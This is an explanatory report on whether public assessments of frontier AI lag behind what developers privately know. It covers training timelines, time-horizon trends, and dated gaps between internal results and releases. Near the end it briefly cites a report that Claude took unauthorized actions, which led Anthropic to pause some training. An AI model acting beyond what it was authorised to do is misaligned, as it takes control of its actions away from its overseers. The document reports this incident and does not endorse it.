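# What AI developers privately know about coming models, and whether public assessments lag behind it

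## What developers know about coming models and what outsiders can see

The few companies that train the world's most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. By late 2025, the computing for one of their training runs cost about $500 million, and the next generation looked likely to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science that over 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Companies plan projects of that size well ahead, so at any given time they know things about their next model, and perhaps the one after it, that nobody outside knows.

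Governments and the public rely on assessors outside the AI companies to judge what AI can do and what risks it carries. These assessors work mostly from released models, executives' statements and filings to investors, and they forecast by extending past trends. If developers' private knowledge would change those forecasts, usually in the same direction, then public assessments are systematically late. Testing that claim requires first defining "late" and establishing what the private knowledge consists of.

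### One model, from decision to release

An AI developer knows roughly how much computing power it will have in a year's time and how it plans to divide it, because it has to arrange chips, buildings and electricity long before it trains a model. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Outsiders can see the overall scale of investment because the sums are too large to hide. Meta has announced plans worth $65 billion and OpenAI plans worth $500 billion, and some planned sites would each draw more than a gigawatt. Research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on computing power, but outsiders can't tell from the size of a data centre how much of its capacity will go to one big training run.

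While the hardware is on order, researchers train small models with the methods they are considering. They fit a scaling law, which is a formula relating a model's error to its size, data and computing power, to the results and use it to predict the large model's error. They also learn which methods worked or failed at small scale. Outsiders normally see neither the prediction nor the test results. The prediction covers only error, and a lower error does not guarantee a more useful product. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 improved about as much as scaling laws implied, but the company still discontinued it.

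During pretraining, staff watch the model's error fall and can compare it with the prediction while the run is still going. Developers usually say nothing publicly about a frontier run, and outsiders rarely learn its starting date beforehand. Anthropic made an exception at the end of November 2026. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model to January.

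Pretraining yields a base model, which the developer refines in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications, so they collect a series of scores for a model they haven't yet announced. Since early 2025 a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when answering. This has made progress harder for outsiders to assess, because they can estimate the size of a pretraining run from chips and power but have little information about these other sources of improvement.

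Developers run their own evaluations of a finished candidate model before release, and they usually publish a selection of the results on release day. Occasionally a result comes out earlier. In July 2025, outsiders learned that an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model had solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, though they could not test the model themselves.

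Employees may by then be using the model in their own work. This internal deployment can come long before a release, or without one. During it, the developer also learns whether the model speeds up the making of its successor. Anthropic evidently thinks this step matters. Along with the delay, it asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones.

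Most assessors can start their own tests only when a model is released, though governments sometimes get access earlier. In 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request and to allow for capability assessments, before releasing it to the public on July 9 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). The number of months between an internal result and a public one varies a good deal between models.

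### The private evidence by kind

The things a developer knows along the way differ in how much they would help a forecaster:

- Planned runs, meaning their size, date and method. Size and date suggest when the next jump will come. The method is what indicates whether that jump will lie on the old trend line.
- Computing power on order, together with its division between training, research and customers.
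- Predictions from small runs, including the failures, which companies have little reason to publish.
- Scores of unfinished models. These are the closest thing to reading next season's benchmark results in advance.
- Measures of how far AI speeds up the staff, such as surveys and estimates of the pace of progress inside the company.
- Research roadmaps. They are the least reliable item, since research plans fail all the time, but they reach further ahead than anything else here.

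In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, got unusually good access to some of this information. It spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR reviewed the company's own performance results (some for unreleased models), figures on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica does not mention planned training runs or roadmaps, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

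METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is hard to dismiss, because facts that explain why progress sped up are very useful to forecasters and even more useful to competitors.

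Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has a public and a private version, gives a sense of how far the two kinds of account can differ. METR read the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. The private version added a number and an admission of doubt,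 which are enough to change a forecast even though they don't reveal a secret breakthrough.

### The assessors and how they extrapolate

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest public assessment. It synthesises published research, and its advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. The United Nations now has a comparable body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Its next annual report will feed into a UN dialogue in May 2027. The UN panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

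Two smaller organisations produce many of the measurements that such reports draw on. Epoch AI, a research group, makes outside estimates of figures that companies do not publish. It tracks the computing power used in training runs and the price of running models, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists new data on OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding. Epoch also combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is best known for the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time, or 80% of the time. Its researchers measure how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, give the tasks to AI agents, and fit a curve of success against task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, so even the newest model on the chart is one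 that its developer has already decided to make available.

To extrapolate, a forecaster plots the horizons of successive leading models against time, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale, and draws a straight line through them. The slope gives a doubling time *d*. If the last known horizon is *H(c)*, at month *c*, the forecast for a later month *t* is:

*H(t)* = *H(c)* × 2^((*t* − *c*)/*d*)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that in late 2025 leading systems completed tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success, and that this task length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would reach 64 hours, or eight working days, after seven doublings, which take 49 months. This fits the Report's projection of tasks lasting several days by 2030.

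The forecast depends almost entirely on *d*. METR revised its task suite in early 2026, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, concluded from the revision that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with 3.3-fold under the old estimate. At tenfold a year, the same seven doublings take 25 months, which puts the eight-day task in early 2028. METR's original paper had noted a possible speed-up, but the evidence was six data points, and few people wanted to base a forecast on so few.

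The measurements have also become less reliable. As models solve more of the task suite, estimates of the longest horizons depend on fewer and fewer hard tasks and on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. An error of that kind distorts the most recent part of the trend, which matters most to forecasters.

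### What the International AI Safety Report concedes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 and based on evidence that appeared before December 2025, states that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the public ones. It describes outside knowledge of how companies build, evaluate and deploy advanced models as limited, especially for systems deployed internally. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models scored in internal tests. Much of this stays undisclosed, partly for reasons the report accepts as legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets.

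The Report also says that nobody maintains a comprehensive, continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities, and that existing reviews, including the Report itself, are "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". For example, it puts the longest tasks that AI could complete half the time at about 2.5 hours in 2025. Early in 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by a METR staff member. A policymaker who opened the new Report that winter therefore saw a figure about half the latest measurement.

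On the years to 2030 the writers mostly decline to pick a forecast. They present four scenarios from the OECD, the economic organisation of mainly rich countries, and treat all of them as plausible:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks of some hours quickly, but unreliably and with much human support |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants, with limited ability to learn new skills |
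| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks in digital environments |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass humans in cognitive tasks, as remote workers would |

A range this wide is unlikely to turn out wrong or out of date. The Report's specific figures, such as the seven-month doubling time, are more vulnerable to both. It also gives two different figures for how much the computing power used in the largest training runs will grow by 2030. A summary box gives 125-fold, while the chapter behind it gives roughly 3,000-fold, assuming that growth continues at five times a year. At that rate, computing power would grow 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so the two figures may start from different years, but the Report does not explain the difference.

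The most important gap for forecasting concerns AI that helps to build AI. The writers find minimal empirical understanding of this feedback loop, although it is the most likely reason for a trend to accelerate. In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. Evidence from inside a company would bear directly on that disagreement, but it was not public in February 2026.

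The Report's writers have tried to update it more often. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, they explained why the first edition, from January 2025, needed supplements. The Australian government published the first of two, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025), on 15 October. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), covered safeguards and risk management and appeared in *International AI Safety Report 2025* on 25 November. The 2026 edition seems to have had no supplement so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still cites the February text, with an access date of 21 October.

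### What it means for a forecast to lag

Old data do not by themselves make an extrapolation less accurate. Suppose a time horizon is 1 hour in month 0 and doubles every 6 months throughout. A forecaster whose data stop at month 3 has a last reading of 1.4 hours and, by extending the trend to month 18, correctly predicts 8 hours. A developer who already has the figures for month 6 has a three-month information lead but makes the same forecast.

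Now suppose the horizon is again 1 hour at month 0, but its doubling time then drops from 6 months to 3. It will reach 64 hours in month 18. In month 6, an outsider with data only to month 3, when the horizon was 2 hours, assumes the old doubling time and forecasts about 11 hours for month 18. An insider with data to month 6, when the horizon was 4 hours, makes the same assumption and forecasts 16 hours.

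Each miss can be measured as a lag in months, which is the time between when the real horizon reaches the forecast level and when the forecaster expected it to. The outsider forecast 11 hours for month 18, but the real horizon passes 11 hours halfway through month 10, so the forecast lags by 7.5 months.

| Forecaster | Last data | Doubling time assumed | Forecast for month 18 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
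| Outsider, old pace | Month 3: 2 hours | 6 months | About 11 hours | 7.5 months |
| Insider, old pace | Month 6: 4 hours | 6 months | 16 hours | 6 months |
| Outsider who knows the new pace | Month 3: 2 hours | 3 months | 64 hours | None |

Three extra months of data shorten the insider's lag by a month and a half. Knowing the new pace removes the whole lag, even with the older data. In general, if the pace changed before the data end and the forecaster still uses the old pace, the lag is (*t* − *c*) × (1 − *d*new/*d*old). The lag grows as the forecast extends further ahead, so an assessor can be nearly right about next quarter and badly wrong about the year after next.

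The formula also applies when progress slows. If the doubling time lengthens from 3 months to 6, the same outsider expects 45 hours in month 18 when the true figure is 8, so the forecast runs 15 months early. A systematic lag therefore requires, besides secrecy, that progress speeds up more often than it slows down, or at least that forecasters miss speed-ups more often than slowdowns.

A real outsider would refit the line as new points came in, but this would improve the forecast only slowly. At month 3, the new trend gives 2 hours where the old one would have given 1.4. With few models, noisy tests and corrections of up to 20%, one high reading is weak evidence that the trend has changed. Waiting for more readings is statistically sound but takes months.

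An insider may not have to wait, because an insider may know why the reading is high. The explanation in the LessWrong post on METR's revised figures was a guess. The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, which developers had been scaling up from a small base, and expected the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers know that share and their plans for it. The METR staff member who wrote in March 2026 was in the outsider's position. The old doubling time implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and forecasts only a month old already felt "much too conservative".

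But even people with access to the evidence may not be able to explain it. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about what it meant.

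## Three answers to whether outside assessments lag

People who follow AI closely disagree about how much the knowledge gap between developers and outside assessors matters. Some think it already makes public assessments late, and that assessments will fall much further behind once AI speeds up AI research. Others put the insiders' lead at two or three months and think outsiders can manage with that for now. Sceptics think insiders are mostly guessing like everyone else, and have a large financial stake in what the public believes.

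### Kokotajlo's case: a lag that grows with progress

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a small research nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), he said that part of his job there had been to forecast the future of AI. He resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely about where the industry was heading.

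He set out the basic argument with Dean Ball, a policy analyst, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public knew too little to debate such laws properly. They pointed out that the most advanced research increasingly happens inside a few large companies, which rarely publish it. Those companies say society should set AI policy democratically, but Ball and Kokotajlo thought this impossible while even many experts had no idea what the companies were building. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws, or do nothing when it ought to act.

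In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when it is publicly announced. He gave no data for this. His main concern was what happens as companies approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects company leaders to keep such a system secret for longer while they use it to automate their research and build its successors, because they would fear provoking a public backlash, spurring on competitors, or being shut down by the government. Secrecy would also become easier, because automated research needs fewer people and companies will probably restrict information more tightly.

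He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects the Chinese government to find out about AGI in much the same way, whether or not the American public knows. If he is right, secrecy would do more to keep voters uninformed than to slow rivals.

The same delay leaves a larger gap between private and public systems when progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month delay means the best private system can handle tasks 2.4 times as long as the best public one can. If task length grows tenfold a year, they are 5.6 times as long. And if AI progress speeds up because of AI research, the speed-up starts inside the companies, and outsiders who extend the old trend can't know that it has changed.

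Kokotajlo told the senators that even the staff may eventually lose track. Once AI systems do all the research, he said, humans would be like a company's board of directors, relying on AI-generated explanations of work that keeps getting faster. He gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. Less than six weeks later, his own group shortened its forecasts because METR's findings about Anthropic surprised it, as *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explained.

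OpenAI has also come to think that disclosing specific risks, incidents and safeguards isn't enough. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it wrote that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the labs. It thinks AI companies, itself included, should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

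The figures OpenAI released with this statement show how quickly the use of AI inside a company can change. Before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human one. No public benchmark would have shown this. But OpenAI warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures. A forecaster can therefore tell from them that something important has changed, but not how much to adjust the trend line.

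Kokotajlo's proposals for disclosure have become more ambitious over time. In the TIME article, he and Ball asked that a company tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, without explaining how it got there. A government institute could pass on the news without naming the company. The AI Futures Project essay proposes that a company whose models passed certain benchmark scores publish its best internal results on all the capabilities of interest. The company would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. In a 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo named "total research transparency" as a founding principle for a deal with China to slow AI down. He used to worry that openness would intensify the race between developers, but he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless.

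The 2024 and 2025 proposals would reveal what private systems can already do. Neither covers companies' forecasts, although an outsider who has the latest scores but misjudges the pace of progress will still end up far behind. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* lists forecasts, benchmark results and survey data among the things experts want companies to share. Other proposals focus on the pace itself. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, would like to see internal measures such as how much AI raises staff productivity, according to 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks*. In August 2026 IFP, a think tank, recommended that frontier companies publish information on trends in the automation of AI research. That information would probably be more useful for correcting an extrapolation than another set of scores.

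### Shlegeris's crystal ball

Buck Shlegeris gives a much smaller estimate of the insiders' advantage in his 2026 post *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* He runs Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and often talks to researchers at frontier companies.

He compares two ways of learning more than he does now. One is a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months later. The other is a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that employees normally get. He estimates that the two would be equally good for learning things that help make AI go well if *n* were 2.5 months, though he is not very sure of the figure. The company staff he has asked gave a similar median, but he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

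Much of his reasoning concerns competition. Companies now tend to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, so their staff don't learn about new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. He grants that OpenAI held back GPT-4 and o1 for many months, but its lead has since shrunk, and he doubts it could still delay releasing a leading model for that long and stay competitive.

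An employee also sees inside only one company. If the most interesting secret belongs to a competitor, the employee has to wait for it like any outsider, or rely on gossip. Companies also keep some information from their own staff. Shlegeris thinks being a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

He doesn't think the companies have many important technical secrets. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, are not far behind closed ones, even though their makers have less computing power and worse data. If the leading companies had many important secret methods, the gap should be larger. But he notes that the makers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the outputs of leading models, so their methods may be further behind than their scores suggest.

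Shlegeris lists three secrets that did matter. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them, and these would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. OpenAI was initially secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step in writing, which later proved very important for capabilities and safety. He also believes that OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents working through many steps would not be enough for massive gains. Outsiders with that information would have forecast slower progress.

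Insiders can be surprised too. The public reaction to ChatGPT seems to have astonished even the people who built it, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was much better than most staff at American companies had expected.

The 2.5 months is not a general measure of how far public assessments lag, because Shlegeris is unusually well informed for an outsider. He hears rumours, and occasionally someone tells him what sounds like an important trade secret. For a committee that works from published evidence, the crystal ball would have to look further ahead to be worth as much as the job. The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, was already at least two months old on publication. The estimate also describes an ordinary technical employee, whereas the chief executive knows which training runs the company plans. If taking the job would close just over half of the gap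 between what Shlegeris knows and what the chief executive knows, and if the value of information rises in proportion, then the chief executive's advantage would be worth nearly five months.

Shlegeris thinks employees' most important advantage over outsiders is knowing how companies train their current models to be safe and what goes wrong when they do. He gives the example of character training, which shapes how a model behaves. Companies publish very little about it. He ranks knowledge of capabilities second and technical methods last. The estimate is therefore not mainly about forecasting, and someone who only wanted to predict capabilities would weigh these differently and might arrive at a larger or smaller number.

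Shlegeris's figure therefore conflicts less with Kokotajlo's three to nine months than it seems to. Kokotajlo was estimating how long the public waits to hear about a single new capability, while Shlegeris was estimating the value of everything an employee learns to someone who already hears much of it informally. Both estimates are guesses, and both could be roughly right.

The two men agree even more about the future. Shlegeris expects the employees' advantage to shrink at first, as competition speeds up releases, but he warns that it could grow again if one company pulls ahead. If a company's AI systems speed up its research and it becomes confident of its lead, it has less reason to release its best model. It can keep that model for internal research and give customers a weaker one. There may also be less gossip. Even quick releases could become less informative, because companies earn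 more from finished applications than from direct access to models, and an application reveals less about how the underlying model works.

A lead of 2.5 months would also matter more in such a period. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, that lead means tasks 1.3 times as long. If it grows tenfold a year, they are 1.6 times as long. Growth could be even faster if AI took over much of the research. Shlegeris worries that much of an outsider's work might then be irrelevant if it ran two months behind, and that the public might give its views only after companies or governments had made irreversible decisions. However, new laws or pressure from employees could make companies more open.

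His warning depends on two conditions. The first is that AI speeds up research, which seems to have begun. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically. The second is that a single company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its competitors. A speed-up at Anthropic does not establish the second condition, since its rivals also use AI in their research.

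### The sceptics' case against deferring to insiders

In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Industry leaders had been promising that larger models would keep bringing large gains for some years to come. Many of them now said that the way forward was to let models compute for longer when answering. In their December essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor took this quick change of story as a reason to stop deferring to insiders, though they thought it premature to declare the end of scaling.

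They accepted that companies have private information, such as the performance of unreleased models. But because many companies were close to the state of the art and some published openly, they put the advantage at a few months at most, which they considered minor for a forecast three years ahead. They also thought that people overestimate what the companies know. Insiders had long hinted that outsiders would worry more if they knew the facts. When whistleblowers spoke up, they relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else, although they also revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

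They also gave little weight to technical expertise. Universities have as much of it as companies, they argued, and forecasters need little of it to extend a trend line. The course of a technology also depends on business and society, where engineers have no special insight. Their main example is self-driving cars, about which industry leaders were too optimistic for most of a decade.

Knowing about new models a few months early hardly matters to a three-year forecast if the pace of progress stays the same. But if the doubling time has just halved and a forecaster doesn't notice, the progress they expect to take three years will take only 18 months. Early knowledge can therefore be very useful if it reveals the change. Insiders have this advantage only if they recognise the change themselves, and the sceptics' main point is that they often don't.

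Later events partly support both sides. The story that insiders switched to in late 2024 was largely correct, and OpenAI's staff had some basis for it because the company had already built o1 to compute for longer when answering. Narayanan and colleagues expected this approach to bring quick gains. They were more doubtful about the long run, because reinforcement learning had earlier produced breakthroughs in games but hadn't spread much beyond them. The faster growth in METR's revised figures suggests they were too doubtful about software work.

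But the episode also counts against the idea that secrets always make outside assessments lag. In 2024, companies had apparently finished larger training runs without releasing the models, possibly because the results were disappointing. Outsiders who had known this early might have predicted slower progress, and for a while that prediction would have seemed well informed.

The sceptics' other argument is about incentives, and their example is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. While he worked there, the company needed investors to pay for ever larger models, so he had a reason to promote scaling. He then started a company, Safe Superintelligence, with far less capital than its rivals, and began to say that the age of scaling was over. The sceptics suggest only that his new position may explain the change. He may equally have changed his mind because the large training runs were disappointing.

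The general argument holds even if no one is lying. A bold prediction can bring in investors, customers and recruits today, and by the time it fails, most people have forgotten it. People who already expect dramatic progress are also more likely to join an AI company, where they spend their days with colleagues who agree with them. When many insiders make the same forecast, they may therefore not have reached it independently.

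By 2026 critics were applying similar reasoning to warnings about AI. In September, experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). If these critics are right, a company's warning about its own product may serve its interests, which makes the warning less convincing than if it went against them. The warning could still be true, so the critics' argument is a reason to look for other evidence rather than to dismiss it.

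Company spending is another kind of evidence. Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, also from December 2024, pointed to the quarter of a trillion dollars that the technology industry planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year as a signal that companies "have already seen something real". Spending on this scale is harder to fake than an interview. It is good evidence that executives believe their forecasts, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts are correct. The article concedes that bets on whole sectors have gone wrong before, such as those on clean technology in the 2000s.

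Kokotajlo expects executives to hide progress, while the sceptics expect the same executives to inflate it. They could well do both. Grand claims about the world in five years attract money and give competitors nothing they can use, whereas a precise account of this month's internal results helps competitors and may bring in regulators. On this reasoning, companies would tend to overstate the distant future and say too little about the present. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an example of saying too little about the present, since its public version made the speed-up from AI sound smaller than the private version did. An assessor who marks down everything a company says would have underestimated the speed-up even more.

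Exaggeration is easier to catch when a prediction has a date and a test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* provides both for Anthropic's forecast. The forecast would count as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of several kinds of work, including all or nearly all AI research and development. The post adds that company employees, at least, should find the research part fairly easy to judge. Outsiders would presumably find it harder, so even checking whether insiders were honest may require some of their private information.

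### Where the answers can be tested

The disagreement comes down to five questions of fact:

- Developers may know about a capability as much as nine months before the public does, as Kokotajlo guessed, or hardly any earlier now that competition forces quick releases, as Shlegeris believes.
- If developers can predict what a planned training run will produce, then their plans contain real knowledge of future progress, but the sceptics think that insiders' predictions are about as rough as anyone's.
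- Data centres, chip orders and investor filings may already give away most of what matters about those plans, in which case secrecy costs assessors little.
- The sceptics' argument implies that company leaders have promised too much, and Kokotajlo's that outside assessors have predicted too little, which past forecasts can confirm or contradict.
- If well-informed outsiders change their forecasts a great deal when a company shows them private evidence, then that evidence was worth more than Shlegeris's 2.5 months would suggest.

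## How many months pass between an internal result and a public assessment

The delay, for which Kokotajlo and Shlegeris each give a single number, consists of four waits: from the internal result to its announcement, from the announcement to the model's release (if it is released), from the release to an outside assessor's test, and from the test to a published assessment. The developer controls the first two, and the other two depend mostly on how fast assessors work.

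### Cases with dates

GPT-4 is the usual example of a long wait. OpenAI stated in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model "finished training in August of 2022". It announced and released GPT-4 together in March 2023, so the public had neither the scores nor the model for about seven months. OpenAI spent that time testing and improving the model, so the version released in March was better than the one its staff had in August.

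The wait for o1 looks even longer, but the dates are weaker evidence. Shlegeris counts ten months, from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The first date comes from press reports and marks only the existence of a line of research. OpenAI probably finished o1 well after that, so ten months is closer to how long the company kept a method to itself than to how long it had the finished model.

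The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are better because they come from Anthropic's system card, the long document of test results that accompanies a new model. Staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026, and the card is dated April 7, six weeks later, though Shlegeris calls it a month. Outsiders already knew by then that the model existed. On March 26, after an accidental data leak, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model that represented "a step change" in performance, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*.

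Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity, and decided against a general release. Fable 5, which Quartz described as the company's first general release of a Mythos-class model, launched on June 9, 15 weeks after staff had started using Mythos Preview. Three days later the company suspended access to comply with a US national security order, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*.

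In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The risk report that revealed the model came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders therefore waited at least 30 days to hear of it.

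OpenAI announced its Mathematical Olympiad result in July 2025, the same month as the contest, so the result was at most a few weeks old when outsiders heard of it. In September 2026, Friar (2026) wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that one of OpenAI's internal models had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question that had been open for roughly 90 years. But a prompt announcement doesn't show how long the model behind the result has existed.

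For GPT-6 Astra, the public dates give only a minimum for this gap. On August 14, 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. By September 5, the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, was writing about the period before general release in the past tense. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that the model had raised productivity so much that some plans moved forward by six months.

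| Model | Earliest dated internal evidence | First public results | General release | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: training ends | March 2023 | March 2023 | OpenAI |
| o1 | November 2023: research project exists | September 2024 | September 2024 | Press reports for the start date |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025: contest result | July 2025 | None at announcement | OpenAI's announcement; age of the model unknown |
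| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026: staff use | April 7, 2026 | None; Fable 5 followed on June 9 | Anthropic; press reports for Fable 5 |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By July 15, 2026: staff use | August 14, 2026 | None planned | Anthropic's risk report, through press reports |
| GPT-6 Astra | By August 14, 2026: release slowed | By September 8, 2026 | By September 5, 2026 | Press report and an employee's post |
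| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | Unknown | By September 8, 2026 | None at announcement | OpenAI |

The count for GPT-4 starts at the end of training, but the count for Mythos Preview starts when staff could use the model. Anthropic wrote that early indications during training had suggested very strong general capabilities. These worried the company enough that it reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Its researchers therefore knew something important before February 24, and a count from the end of training would exceed six weeks.

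The table also can't include models that no outsider has heard of. Long waits are the most likely to be missing, because some haven't ended yet.

### Results come sooner, models later

Even so, of the two waits that developers control, the wait for results seems to be getting shorter and the wait for a model people can use seems to be getting longer. The public waited seven months for any results from GPT-4 and perhaps ten for o1, but only six weeks for Mythos Preview. The wait for a model people can use was 15 weeks for the Mythos class, and Model 2 has no planned release.

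For assessors, a developer's results are only a partial substitute for access to the model, because the developer chooses which tests to run and which scores to publish. An assessor with access can try tasks the developer didn't think of and check whether the published scores depend on an unusually favourable setup.

By the end of November 2026 Anthropic was delaying releases, although Shlegeris had expected competition to speed up companies' releases, at least for a while. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that his company had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passages about the delay. Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers,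 the filters that catch dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

The pause on releases lengthens the information lead unless the company publishes results in the meantime. The delay to internal deployment could make the lead look shorter in a table like the one above, because the count would start later, even though the people testing the model would already know its scores. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run doesn't add to the lead yet, because the model doesn't exist and has no results.

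Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). So if Anthropic keeps a model to itself, a competitor will probably release a comparable one within a few months, and assessors can then see roughly what such models can do. This won't work if the leading companies all hold back their models at the same time.

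By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models first to selected partners and slowing some releases or pausing some training, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). These were signs that quick public release was becoming a weaker safeguard against long delays in assessment, though OpenAI still released Astra within weeks.

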